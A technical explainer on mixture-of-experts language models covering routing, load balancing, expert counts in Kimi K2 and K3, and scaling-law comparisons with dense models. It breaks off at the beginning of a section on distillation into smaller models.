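Speculative decoding speeds up replies most when the server has spare capacity. With one user, checking extra tokens adds almost no time, but in a large batch the rejected tokens take up time that other requests could have used. LMSYS found that on ordinary chat the large model rejected about five of every eight tokens it checked. Having the server skip the tokens least likely to be accepted raised throughput by 68% with 256 simultaneous requests, but made no difference or slightly reduced it with fewer than 8. A large sparse model, by contrast, is cheapest per token when the server is busy.

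## How mixture-of-experts models work

In nearly every layer of Kimi K3, a small component called the router selects a few of the parallel feed-forward blocks, or experts, to process each token. The model therefore uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on each token. Attention works as it would in a dense model.

### One token through one layer

A token reaches an MoE layer as a list of numbers, x, that reflects the token and the text before it. The layer then does four things:

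1. The router multiplies x by a small matrix of its own parameters, which gives one score for each expert.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. The layer sends x to the k experts with the highest weights. Each is an ordinary feed-forward block with its own parameters, and each produces a new list of numbers.
4. The layer multiplies each new list by its expert's weight and adds the results together.

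As a formula:

y = Σ pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here pᵢ(x) is the weight of expert i and Eᵢ(x) is its output. The model adds y to x and passes the sum to the next layer.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the router's scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. Some designs apply softmax to all four scores, which gives weights of 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. The output is then 0.64 times the first expert's list plus 0.23 times the second's, and the other two experts are not run. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), the Google paper that made such layers practical for language models, instead discards all but the top k scores before applying softmax. The two weights would then be 0.73 and 0.27, which add up to 1.

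The weights also make it possible to train the router. A tiny change to the router's parameters usually doesn't change which k experts are chosen, so training can't use the choice alone to improve those parameters. But it does change the weights, and therefore the output. If giving a chosen expert more weight would have reduced the model's error, training raises that expert's score for similar tokens.

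### Parts of one model

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are parts of a single model, not separate specialist models that vote on an answer. Training adjusts them together with the router, the attention layers and everything else. Each expert outputs a list of several thousand numbers, which is useless without the later layers that trained alongside that expert. Each MoE layer has its own router and experts, so a token that passes through 60 MoE layers and visits 8 routed experts in each goes through 480 different experts.

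The experts seldom match human subject areas either. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) examined a standard MoE model with 14 billion total and 1 billion active parameters. They recorded the router's weights for the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents, then grouped tokens with similar routing into 32 clusters. Typical clusters were prepositions, proper names, definite articles, and linking verbs such as "is". A medical article and a film review both contain many of these words, so they use many of the same experts.

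The cluster descriptions are only rough labels written by an AI tool, but a second test supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues took 20 million web documents sorted into 24 subjects and compared how heavily each expert was used for each subject. For most pairs of subjects, the similarity was above 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Subject matter has some influence, particularly in the later layers, and Shazeer and colleagues reported experts that specialized by meaning as well as syntax. But a standard MoE model has no "biology expert" that could be extracted and used on its own.

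### Where Kimi K2's trillion parameters are

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2*, gives enough detail to calculate the model's parameter count from its parts. K2 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. Each expert consists of three matrices, two that convert this list to 2,048 numbers and one that converts back to 7,168. Of the model's 61 layers, one is dense and 60 have experts.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
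|---|---|---|
| One expert | 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 | 44 million |
| Routed experts in one layer | 384 × 44 million | 16.9 billion |
| Routed experts in the whole model | 60 × 16.9 billion | 1.01 trillion |
| Experts that one token uses | 60 × 9 × 44 million | 23.8 billion |

The routed experts make up about 98% of the published total of 1.04 trillion parameters. In each layer, a token uses 8 routed experts plus one shared expert that processes every token, which is why the last row has a 9. The published active count is 32.6 billion, so attention, the dense layer, the vocabulary tables and the routers must account for the 8.8 billion outside the experts.

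South Korea's A.X K2 offers a check on this arithmetic. *A.X K2 Technical Report* gives it the same widths and number of layers as Kimi K2, and the same 8 routed experts plus one shared expert per token, but only 256 routed experts per layer. By the calculation above, having 128 fewer experts in each of 60 layers should make it 338 billion parameters smaller than Kimi K2. The published totals differ by about 350 billion, and the active parameter counts are nearly equal.

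One more expert in each of K2's MoE layers would add 2.6 billion parameters to the total but only about 430,000 to the active count. Those 430,000 are all in the routers, which need another row of parameters to score the new expert. The main limits on the number of experts are the memory and communication needed to serve the model and the difficulty of training so many experts evenly.

### Keeping all the experts in use

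Without a mechanism to balance the load, a router tends to keep choosing the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues explained that this imbalance reinforces itself, because the experts that the router picks early on get more training and improve, so the router picks them more often. The rarely used experts take up memory and contribute almost nothing. The heavily used ones slow the whole model down, because the chips that hold them have more tokens to process while the other chips wait.

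#### Penalties and capacity limits

Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the router's scores so that tokens sometimes went to experts that would otherwise have scored too low. They also added two penalties to the loss that training minimizes. The first penalized differences in the total weight each expert received. Experts with equal total weight could still receive different numbers of tokens, since one could receive a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones, so the second penalty evened out the number of tokens.

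Four years later, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used a single penalty, known as an auxiliary loss:

auxiliary loss = α × N × Σ fᵢ × Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives that expert across all tokens. If four experts are used equally, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/4 and the formula gives α. If every token goes to the same expert with full weight, it gives 4α. Training can't adjust fᵢ directly, because it results from all-or-nothing choices, but it can adjust Pᵢ. The downward pressure on each Pᵢ is proportional to fᵢ, so the most overloaded expert's average weight falls fastest. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.00001 and chose 0.01.

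Mixture-of-experts models trained on Google's chips needed a hard limit on the tokens per expert, because the chips required the software to fix the size of every calculation in advance. Each expert's capacity is its equal share of the batch multiplied by a capacity factor. With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts and a factor of 1.25, an expert can take 160 tokens. If the router sends it 170, the last 10, called dropped tokens, skip the expert and go on to the next layer unchanged. If the router sends only 100, the chip fills the other 60 places with padding and wastes computation on them.

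A tight limit sped up training. A test model took 72.8 hours to reach a chosen level of quality with a capacity factor of 2.0, but only 62.8 hours with a factor of 1.0, which leaves no slack. With the lower factor, it learned slightly less from each training step but completed the steps faster. Typically, fewer than 1% of tokens were dropped in the team's experiments. Still, a dropped token skips part of the model, and *Maximum Score Routing For Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes a trade-off in which limits cause both dropped tokens and padding, while removing them makes uneven use of the experts less efficient.

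#### DeepSeek's bias adjustment

The auxiliary loss sometimes pushes the router away from the expert that would have predicted the next token best. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that a stronger penalty makes expert use more even but can harm performance on the model's main task when balancing conflicts with specialization.

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), by researchers at DeepSeek, describes a way to balance the load without this conflict. Each expert gets a bias, a number that starts at zero. The layer adds the bias to the expert's score when it chooses the top k, but uses the original score to weight the expert's output. After each batch, the training program counts how often the router chose each expert, then lowers the biases of overused experts and raises those of underused ones by a small fixed amount.

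For example, suppose a popular expert scores 0.52 on some token, an underused one scores 0.50, and the step is 0.001. After 11 batches, the popular expert's adjusted score is 0.509 and the underused expert's is 0.511, so the token switches to the underused expert. Tokens with close scores switch first, and switching matters least for them, while tokens on which the popular expert leads by a wide margin stay with it.

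In tests on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the bias adjustment gave better predictions and more even use of the experts than the auxiliary loss. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, later used it. Developers don't always drop the auxiliary loss completely. Nvidia's experiments in *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) combined the bias adjustment with an auxiliary loss whose coefficient was a hundredth of the one in Switch Transformer.

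The fixed step causes trouble in some layers. *MoE World Tour*, a blog series on these designs, explains that the first few layers are often hard to balance, as are layers in very large models or models with many experts. Many developers avoid the problem in the first layers by leaving them dense. DeepSeek-V3 has three dense layers, while Kimi K2 and K3 have one each.

#### Balancing 896 experts

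K3's sparsity makes this harder. Each token uses 16 of 896 routed experts, so with an even load each expert would process only one token in 56. Moonshot's announcement, *Kimi K3*, describes Quantile Balancing, which calculates the bias directly and has no step size to tune.

According to the newsletter ArXivIQ's summary of the technical report *Kimi K3*, every token has a cutoff, the score an expert must beat to be among the 16. For each expert, the training program measures how far its score was above or below the cutoff on every token in the batch, and sets the bias so that the expert would clear the cutoff on one token in 56. Collecting exact scores for millions of tokens from thousands of chips would take too long, so each chip only counts how many scores fall into each of 1,000 ranges, and the system adds up the counts.

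Even with well-chosen biases, a single batch can send more tokens to some experts than to others. Moonshot places extra copies of busy experts on other chips so that every chip processes the same number of tokens. The biases make sure every expert learns something and the copies keep the chips equally busy, two problems that the auxiliary loss had treated as one. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* reports more stable training with its method than with either the Switch-style penalty or the bias adjustment.

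### From a few experts to hundreds

Early mixture-of-experts designs already had thousands of tiny experts. Since 2017, designers have varied the number of experts, how many each token uses, how large they are and what they receive as input.

| Design | Routed experts per layer | Used per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter model (2017) | 4,096 | 4 | 0 |
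| Switch Transformer, base version (2021) | 128 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 256 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 384 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 896 | 16 | 2 |

Shazeer and colleagues wanted a model that could absorb more text without a matching rise in computation. Their 4-billion-parameter model had 4,096 experts of about a million parameters each, placed between the layers of an LSTM, an older type of network. The largest mixture-of-experts layer they tested had 137 billion parameters. The main obstacle was that each expert received very few tokens. If a batch has 1,024 tokens and each token uses 4 of 4,096 experts, an expert receives one token on average, and the chip spends its time loading parameters instead of calculating. The team solved this by pooling the tokens from all the chips, so that each expert received one large batch.

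Switch Transformer applied mixture-of-experts to a transformer and simplified the routing. Shazeer and colleagues had believed that the router needed to compare at least two experts on every token to learn. Fedus and colleagues showed that sending each token to one expert was enough, which reduced both computation and communication between chips. They also found that training broke down when everything ran in a 16-bit format, and was stable but slower in a 32-bit format. Using 32 bits only inside the router kept training stable without losing the speed of 16 bits.

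#### Small experts and shared experts

When a model uses only one or two large experts per token, each expert has to handle many unrelated kinds of token, and several end up learning the same common patterns. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) made two changes to address this.

Designers can cut each expert into smaller ones and use proportionally more of them per token. A layer with 8 experts that uses 2 per token has 28 possible combinations. Splitting every expert into four gives the layer 32 experts, of which it uses 8, and 10.5 million possible combinations. The total and active parameter counts in the experts stay the same, but the model can select much more finely which parameters to apply to each token.

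The second change is the shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router. It can learn patterns common to all text, so the routed experts don't each have to learn them. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) notes that a chip can run the shared expert while it waits for tokens to travel to and from the routed experts on other chips.

DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter test model, which combined small experts with shared ones, matched one of the company's dense models with about 40% of the computation. The later models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 also use this design.

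#### Experts in a compressed space

Using more experts per token has a cost, because the layer must send the token's whole list of numbers to each one. Elango and colleagues looked for a way to reduce the cost without making the model worse. Three quantities matter in their analysis, with d for the length of the list, m for an expert's inner width and K for the number of experts each token uses:

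- The data sent between chips grows with K × d.
- The data a chip must read to load an expert grows with d × m.
- The quality of the layer depends on K × m, the combined inner width of the chosen experts.

The length of a token's list, d, is the only quantity that appears in both costs but not in the measure of quality, so it is the safest one to shrink. In the LatentMoE design, a matrix compresses the list before the layer sends it to the experts. These experts work only on the compressed version, and a second matrix expands their combined output back to full length. The router still reads the full list, because compressing it could make the choice of experts worse, and shared experts also use the full list. If the list is compressed below a certain length, which depends on the task, it can no longer hold the information the experts need, and quality collapses.

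A designer can use the savings to reduce the model's computing requirements or to add more experts. Elango and colleagues recommend adding experts. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) compares a standard layer, which applies 6 of its 128 experts to lists of 4,096 numbers, with a LatentMoE layer, which applies 22 of its 512 experts to lists of 1,024. Nvidia adopted the LatentMoE design for its released models, including the one described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

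Kimi K3 uses a version of this compression. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a compressed length of 3,584, half of the full 7,168, and an inner width of 3,072 for each expert. Each expert therefore has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072, or 33 million, parameters. Multiplying by 896 experts and 92 MoE layers gives 2.72 trillion, nearly all of the model's parameters. At full width, the same experts would have 5.4 trillion. Kimi K3 also sends each token to 16 experts, compared with K2's 8, but the compression keeps the amount of data sent the same, because 16 lists of 3,584 numbers are as much data as 8 lists of 7,168.

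Moonshot calls its version *Stable* LatentMoE. The two extra matrices lengthen the chain of multiplications, and in a very sparse model some values can grow until training fails. According to ArXivIQ's summary, K3 rescales the experts' combined output before expanding it, and inside each expert it uses a function whose output stays between -100 and 100.

### Making experts separable

A standard MoE model has to keep all its experts in memory even if the user only wants help with mathematics, because the router spreads the words in a mathematical text across all of them. Wang and colleagues ranked a standard model's experts by how much the router used them on questions from one subject, kept the top 32 of 128, deleted the rest, and tested the model on that subject. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, and by about 15 points when they kept only 16 experts. That is a severe loss for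 a small model that scores 42.4% on MMLU, an exam-style test where guessing alone gives 25%.

Earlier projects tried to prevent this by labelling the training text by subject and training separate experts on each part. This requires choosing the subjects in advance, and it limits what the combined model can learn. Wang and colleagues' model, EMO, uses only the boundaries between documents, on the reasoning that one document usually sticks to one subject.

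During training, the router's weights are averaged over all the tokens in a document, and the highest-ranked experts become that document's pool. Every token must then choose its 8 experts from the pool. Two further details were important:

- The size of the pool changes at random from one document to the next. With a fixed size, the model worked well only with subsets of that size.
- The balancing penalty covers many documents at once. When the team calculated it over just a few, it pushed each document's tokens towards many different experts, the opposite of what the pool was for.

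EMO had the same architecture as the standard model and trained on the same trillion tokens of text, but it lost only about 1 point when the team kept 32 experts and 3 points when they kept 16. Its clusters of tokens looked like subjects, such as health, news reporting, US politics and film reviews. The team needed very little data to choose the right experts, sometimes a single example question with its answer.

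Wang and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that the complete EMO model matches the standard one. It scored higher on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) but lower on the other four sets of tests, including 57.9 against 59.7 on tasks that require written answers and 12.0 against 13.9 on school mathematics problems. The gaps are small, but most favor the standard model, so separability may slightly reduce performance.

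The team also gave a 32-expert subset of a model extra training and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not do as well as the subset on its own.

The largest uncertainty is whether the method would work as well on a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 200 times as many parameters as EMO. If it did, keeping a quarter of the experts would shrink K3's weights from 1,561 GB to under 500 GB, small enough to fit on one server with eight H100 chips instead of four such servers. But developers would have to train the model this way from the start to get the full benefit. When Wang and colleagues applied the document rule only in the last stage of a standard model's training, its experts became somewhat separable, but less so than EMO's.

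## How much mixture-of-experts designs gain, and where they fall short

Whether a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model beats a dense one depends on the choice of dense model. Researchers make three different comparisons:

- **Equal active parameters.** Both models use the same number of parameters on each token, so each token takes about the same computation. The MoE model stores more parameters in total.
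- **Equal training compute.** Both models get the same training budget, and each can divide it between active parameters and training tokens in the way that suits it best.
- **Equal total parameters.** Both models need the same memory, so the MoE model does less computation on each token.

MoE models usually win when active parameters or training compute are equal. When total parameters are equal, the winner depends on the training budget.

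*Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (Wael, 2026) makes two of these comparisons for a small MoE model with 21.1 million total parameters and 14.8 million active ones. After training on 426 million tokens of simple stories, the MoE model had a loss of 1.579, compared with 1.655 for a dense model with about the same number of active parameters and 1.561 for a dense model with the same total. It therefore achieved about four fifths of the larger dense model's improvement over the smaller one, with 30% less computation per token than the larger model. Results at this scale are weak evidence about frontier models, but they show that an MoE model can look better or worse than a dense one depending on whether the two are matched on active or total parameters.

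### Equal active parameters

*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that Intel researchers trained on the Aurora supercomputer. One was a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the other was an MoE model with 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion were active. Both had the same number of active parameters and trained on the same 4 trillion tokens, so their training compute was equal. The MoE model averaged 67.0% on nine standard tests, compared with 60.3% for the dense model. It matched the dense model's final accuracy after about 500 billion tokens, an eighth of the training.

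The factor of eight probably overstates the usual advantage. The dense model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, well past the point where more text helps much, so a somewhat better model could pass its final score early in training. Both models also followed a training recipe from an earlier MoE project, which may have suited the MoE model better. About a third of the gap in average score comes from one test, MMLU, where the dense model never did better than guessing (25.9%) and the MoE model reached 47.3%.

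Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger set of experiments in *Slicing and Dicing*, training over 2,000 models with 10 million to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion total parameters. When they held active parameters fixed and raised the ratio of total to active expert parameters from 2 to 128, the loss kept falling throughout. For comparison, Kimi K3 stores 56 times as many routed experts as it uses on each token.

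Li and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from the extra parameters or from dividing the feed-forward block into pieces. When they split dense blocks into smaller parts that were all always active, the models got worse. Their best MoE models grew mostly by adding experts, while the size of each expert stayed nearly the same. Shared experts, which DeepSeek-V3 and the Kimi models all have, gave equal or worse results.

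The gain disappeared in the smallest models. With 10 million or 20 million active parameters, no MoE configuration beat the dense model on the standard amount of data. When the team trained the 10-million-parameter models on 20 times as much data and the 20-million-parameter models on 5 times as much, the results resembled those at 50 million active parameters, where MoE models do beat dense ones. This suggests that the small models had too little training data, since each expert learns only from the tokens it receives.

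#### Diminishing returns in Kimi K2

Moonshot ran similar experiments to decide how many experts Kimi K2 should have. According to *Kimi K2*, the team kept 8 routed experts and one shared expert active per token and varied the total number of routed experts. The final design has 384 routed experts, or 48 for each active one. Designs with 64, 128 and 256 routed experts needed 1.69, 1.39 and 1.15 times as much training compute as the 384-expert design to reach the same loss.

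The table breaks this down into steps and also shows how many parameters each step would add to a model with K2's layers and expert size.

| Routed experts | Parameters added | Compute for the same loss (K2's design = 1) | Compute saved by the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 128 | 169 billion | 1.69 to 1.39 | 18% |
| 128 to 256 | 338 billion | 1.39 to 1.15 | 17% |
| 256 to 384 | 338 billion | 1.15 to 1.00 | 13% |

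Going from 64 to 128 experts adds about 10 billion parameters for each 1% of compute saved, while going from 256 to 384 adds about 26 billion.

Each added expert saves less compute than the one before, but the savings from each doubling do not shrink. Each of the two doublings in the table cuts compute by a factor of about 1.2. The last step adds only 50% more experts and cuts compute by a factor of 1.15, which is at least as good in proportion. These results therefore don't suggest that sparsity had stopped helping at K2's level. But cutting compute by another factor of 1.2 would take another 384 experts and about a trillion more parameters.

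Moonshot also tested a ratio of 64, but chose 48 because greater sparsity makes the infrastructure more complex. The experiments used roughly 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, whereas training K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ by the factor-of-6 rule. Applying these savings to K2 means extrapolating over a factor of several thousand in compute.

### Equal training compute

When only the training budget is fixed, an MoE model can also use fewer active parameters and put the saved compute into more training tokens. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models at Apple with budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP. They varied the sparsity S, the share of experts that a token doesn't use, from 0 (dense) to 98%. At every budget, as sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss, and it was trained on more tokens.

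Abnar and colleagues extended the Chinchilla formula to cover sparsity. With their fitted constants, it is

L = 0.94 + 16,612/N^0.596 + 5,456/D^0.395 + 0.46 × (1 − S)^0.167 + 17.3/((1 − S)^0.160 × N^0.160)

N is the total parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. The two exponents in the last term are the same to three decimal places, so the term depends on (1 − S) × N, which is roughly the active parameter count. The formula therefore penalizes a model separately for having few total parameters, few active parameters and little data. The fourth term additionally rewards sparsity.

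Suppose we start with a dense model of a billion parameters and repeatedly double its total parameters, holding the active parameters and training tokens fixed. By this formula, the first doubling lowers the loss by about 0.07 and the fifth by about 0.04.

The formula is less reliable for very sparse models. Abnar and colleagues fitted it without the models that had 98% sparsity, then tested it on them. The formula explained 99% of the variation in the data used for fitting but only 68% in the test data. Kimi K2 and K3 both have a sparsity of about 98%.

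Other teams found the same pattern in their own training runs. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) refits this type of formula with a somewhat different definition of sparsity and finds that, at all five budgets, more sparsity goes with more total parameters, fewer active ones and lower loss. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found in 446 experiments at Tencent that the best share of parameters to activate falls as the total grows. According to *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), the Ling team's *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) gives another law, which relates the share of experts in use, their size and the training compute.

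#### How much compute the experts save

In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) fitted a single law to dense and MoE models. They trained over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, using at most 32 experts per layer and one expert per token. For a fixed number of experts, their law has the same form as Chinchilla's, with exponents that depend on that number. Going from a dense model to 32 experts lowers the parameter exponent from 0.182 to 0.156 and raises the data exponent from 0.197 to 0.265. An MoE model therefore gains less from each extra active parameter and more from each extra token.

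The table shows the best way to use 10²⁰ FLOP according to this law. The total parameter counts and the last column are calculated from the law's published formulas.

| Experts per layer | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Compute a dense model needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 1 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| 8 | 0.99 billion | about 5 billion | 17 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
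| 32 | 0.67 billion | about 12 billion | 24.9 billion | 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

Training a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 32 experts takes about a third as much compute as training a dense model of the same quality. The MoE model also uses less than half as many parameters on each token as the dense model in the first row, so it takes fewer operations to run. But it has seven times as many parameters to store.

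In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark and colleagues concluded that MoE models are more efficient only up to a certain size. But they trained all their models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the larger ones. According to Abnar and colleagues, a 2024 study by some of the researchers behind *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* increased the amount of text with model size and found that MoE models could outperform dense models at any compute budget.

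Under the scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the advantage grows slightly with scale. At 10²² FLOP, a dense model would need about 3.5 times as much compute to match one with 32 experts, compared with 2.9 times at 10²⁰. That is a small increase for a budget a hundred times as large, and it depends on extrapolating about 20 times beyond their largest runs. On this evidence, a given number of experts works much like a fixed multiplier on the training budget. A developer who switches from dense to MoE gets the multiplier once, and has to add more experts to increase it.

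All these comparisons count operations rather than chip time, which favors MoE models. Vooturi and colleagues had to write their own software for the expert layers, and with it their 6.9-billion-parameter model trained 1.71 times as fast as with a standard implementation. A team using the standard software would lose a good part of the theoretical saving in chip time.

### Equal total parameters

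Even when memory is the limit, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can outperform a dense model of the same total size, although the dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Ludziejewski and colleagues compared three models with 1.1 billion total parameters and equal training compute: one dense, one with two experts per layer and 709 million active parameters, and one with four experts per layer and 426 million active parameters. Over a range of compute budgets, the MoE models reached a lower loss than the dense model while using 36% and 61% fewer operations per token, respectively.

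The MoE models won because their smaller active parameter counts let them train on more text for the same compute. Wael trained all his models on the same number of tokens, so his MoE model couldn't use the compute it saved, and it narrowly lost. This difference in training explains why the two studies disagree.

The advantage disappears once the budget is large relative to the available memory. The next table gives the best number of experts per layer according to the law, with some memory set aside for the cache of a 16,000-token text.

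| Training budget | 24 GB (a gaming card) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² FLOP | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

The amount of training text helps explain the bottom row. An 80 GB chip holds at most 40 billion parameters at 16 bits. With a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, a dense model of that size would train on about 4 trillion tokens, or 100 per parameter. That is already plenty, so with memory limited, the developer gains more from using every parameter on every token than from saving compute to train on more text. This fits Alibaba's choice of a dense design for the heavily overtrained Qwen3-8B.

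These predictions go well beyond the tested range, but Abnar and colleagues found the same pattern in their smaller experiments. With total parameter count and budget fixed, the loss falls and then rises as sparsity increases. The best sparsity is higher for larger models and lower for larger budgets. (Their discussion section reverses the effect of budget, but their analysis of the data supports the version given here.) For models with up to about 500 million total parameters, a dense model was best at most budgets.

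An MoE design therefore makes most sense for a developer with a lot of memory relative to its training budget. Frontier developers have that memory because they serve their models on large groups of chips, and they have enough users to keep the experts in use (see the section on serving). A model for a laptop or a single chip has neither advantage.

### Knowledge and reasoning

So far, the measure of quality has mostly been loss, which averages over every token in the text. Extra parameters may lower the loss by helping the model remember more without making it much better at reasoning.

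*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi et al., 2024) made this argument. As Abnar and colleagues summarize it, MoE models kept improving on memorization tasks as the number of experts grew, but their reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total parameters. They fell behind partly because a dense model with the same total does much more computation on each token. The levelling off is harder to explain this way, since it means that adding experts had stopped helping with reasoning.

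Abnar and colleagues looked for a similar effect by comparing models that differed in sparsity but had the same pretraining loss. The models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and world knowledge, but the denser ones did better on reading comprehension, where a model has to find answers in a passage. The researchers suggest that these questions need more computation per token, but say this needs further analysis. A sparser model could still do better at equal training compute, because it would reach a lower loss.

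If too little computation is the problem, letting the model write out its reasoning should help. Abnar and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using dense Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters and one MoE model from the same family. They varied the length of the answers by changing the length of the worked examples in the prompt. Every model was more accurate with longer answers, and the MoE model gained more accuracy per extra word than would be expected of a dense model with the same number of active parameters. This is only weak evidence that longer reasoning makes up for sparsity in particular, because larger dense models also gained more per word than smaller ones. The MoE model's larger total parameter count may therefore explain its extra gain.

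The Aurora results are at least consistent with a larger effect on knowledge. At equal active parameters, the MoE model led by 21 points on MMLU, which draws on knowledge of many academic subjects, but by only 2.6 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. This fits the quiz of obscure facts described earlier, where MoE models' scores followed total parameters more closely than active ones. The Aurora tests didn't include mathematics or programming, so they can't show whether difficult reasoning improved.

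Models that cover many languages also have a lot to store. Adding languages tends to make a model worse at those it already had, because they compete for the same parameters. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured this decline for 12 languages when the training set grew to 200 languages. It compared models with equal active parameters and the same number of training tokens per language. With 32 experts per layer, the decline was 83% smaller than in a dense model. The models were small, with 93 million to 590 million active parameters in the main experiments.

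There is fairly strong evidence that experts help with knowledge, but the evidence that they do little for reasoning is weaker and comes from small models that didn't get the long reasoning training frontier models now receive. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's announcement, reports strong results on programming and research tasks for a model that uses under 4% of its parameters on each token, so extreme sparsity doesn't prevent good reasoning. A denser model with the same training budget might still reason better, but no developer has published that comparison at frontier scale.

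### Kimi K3's efficiency claim

Moonshot says that K3 has about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2, meaning that it turns compute into capability more effectively. The company measured this itself and doesn't explain in its announcement which losses or tests it compared or at what scale.

Moonshot credits the figure to several changes together, including a new attention mechanism, a new way of passing information between layers, sparser expert layers, and better training methods and data. The figure therefore does not measure the gain from using 896 experts alone.

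K2's experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of K3's claimed improvement came from sparsity alone. K2 has 48 routed experts for each one in use, and K3 has 56. If every doubling of this ratio saves a factor of 1.2, going from 48 to 56 saves a factor of only about 1.04. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from other changes, which may include changes to K3's expert layers, such as the compressed lists that the experts work on.

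K3 also uses more than three times as many active parameters as K2, so its better results don't come from efficiency alone.

### What sparsity means for model size

In the scaling studies, extra experts improve a model with little extra computation per token, so developers have a reason to keep raising total parameters as long as they have the memory. None of the studies that compared models with equal active parameters found a point beyond which adding experts made the model worse.

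The gains come slowly, however. At a factor of 1.2 per doubling, a model with ten times as many experts would match the original with a little over half the training compute. To get an improvement of that size from sparsity alone, K2's successor would have needed about 10 trillion parameters. Frontier training budgets have grown much faster than that, so developers can't rely on extra experts for most of their progress.

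The best number of active parameters also grows with the compute budget, though greater sparsity lowers it. Abnar and colleagues found that, at a fixed level of sparsity, larger budgets called for more parameters, both active and total. Under the scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the best active count with 32 experts rises from 0.67 billion at 10²⁰ FLOP to 12.2 billion at 10²², or roughly as C^0.63, where C is compute. Czech and colleagues found a similar exponent, 0.66, for a sparse model of images and text. Both exponents are higher than the 0.5 in the Chinchilla rule.

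The growth rate is more reliable than the sizes. For dense models, the same law gives an optimum of only about 5 training tokens per parameter, a quarter of Chinchilla's ratio, so it probably overestimates the best model size. The sizes also leave out the cost of serving users, which is lower for models with fewer active parameters.

Increasing sparsity can therefore hold active parameters down for a while as budgets grow. This may partly explain why the active count didn't grow between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. In K3, the active count grew along with the total. If other developers find the next doubling of experts as expensive as K2's experiments suggest, their total and active parameters will probably grow together too.

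## What smaller models can and cannot match

Small models have repeatedly caught up with much larger ones from a few years earlier on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming, but they have made little or no measurable progress at recalling obscure facts.

Stanford's 2025 AI Index Report gives the best-known example of smaller models catching up. It identifies Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, as the smallest model to score above 60% on the exam-style test MMLU in 2022. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed the same mark with 3.8 billion, 142 times fewer. This comparison exaggerates the progress, because DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6% in 2022 with 70 billion parameters. Starting from Chinchilla, the size needed to pass 60% fell about 18-fold in two years, or by half roughly every six months.

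### More text, better text and a teacher

Part of the improvement comes from overtraining. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens is as good as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Developers also choose training text more carefully, removing duplicates and junk so the model learns more from each token.

The third method is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, model (the teacher). The student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, whereas in ordinary training a model learns to predict the one token that came next in the text.

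Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of", and only three words are possible:

| Next word | Student's probability | Target in ordinary training | Target in distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |
| coffee | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 |
| soup | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |

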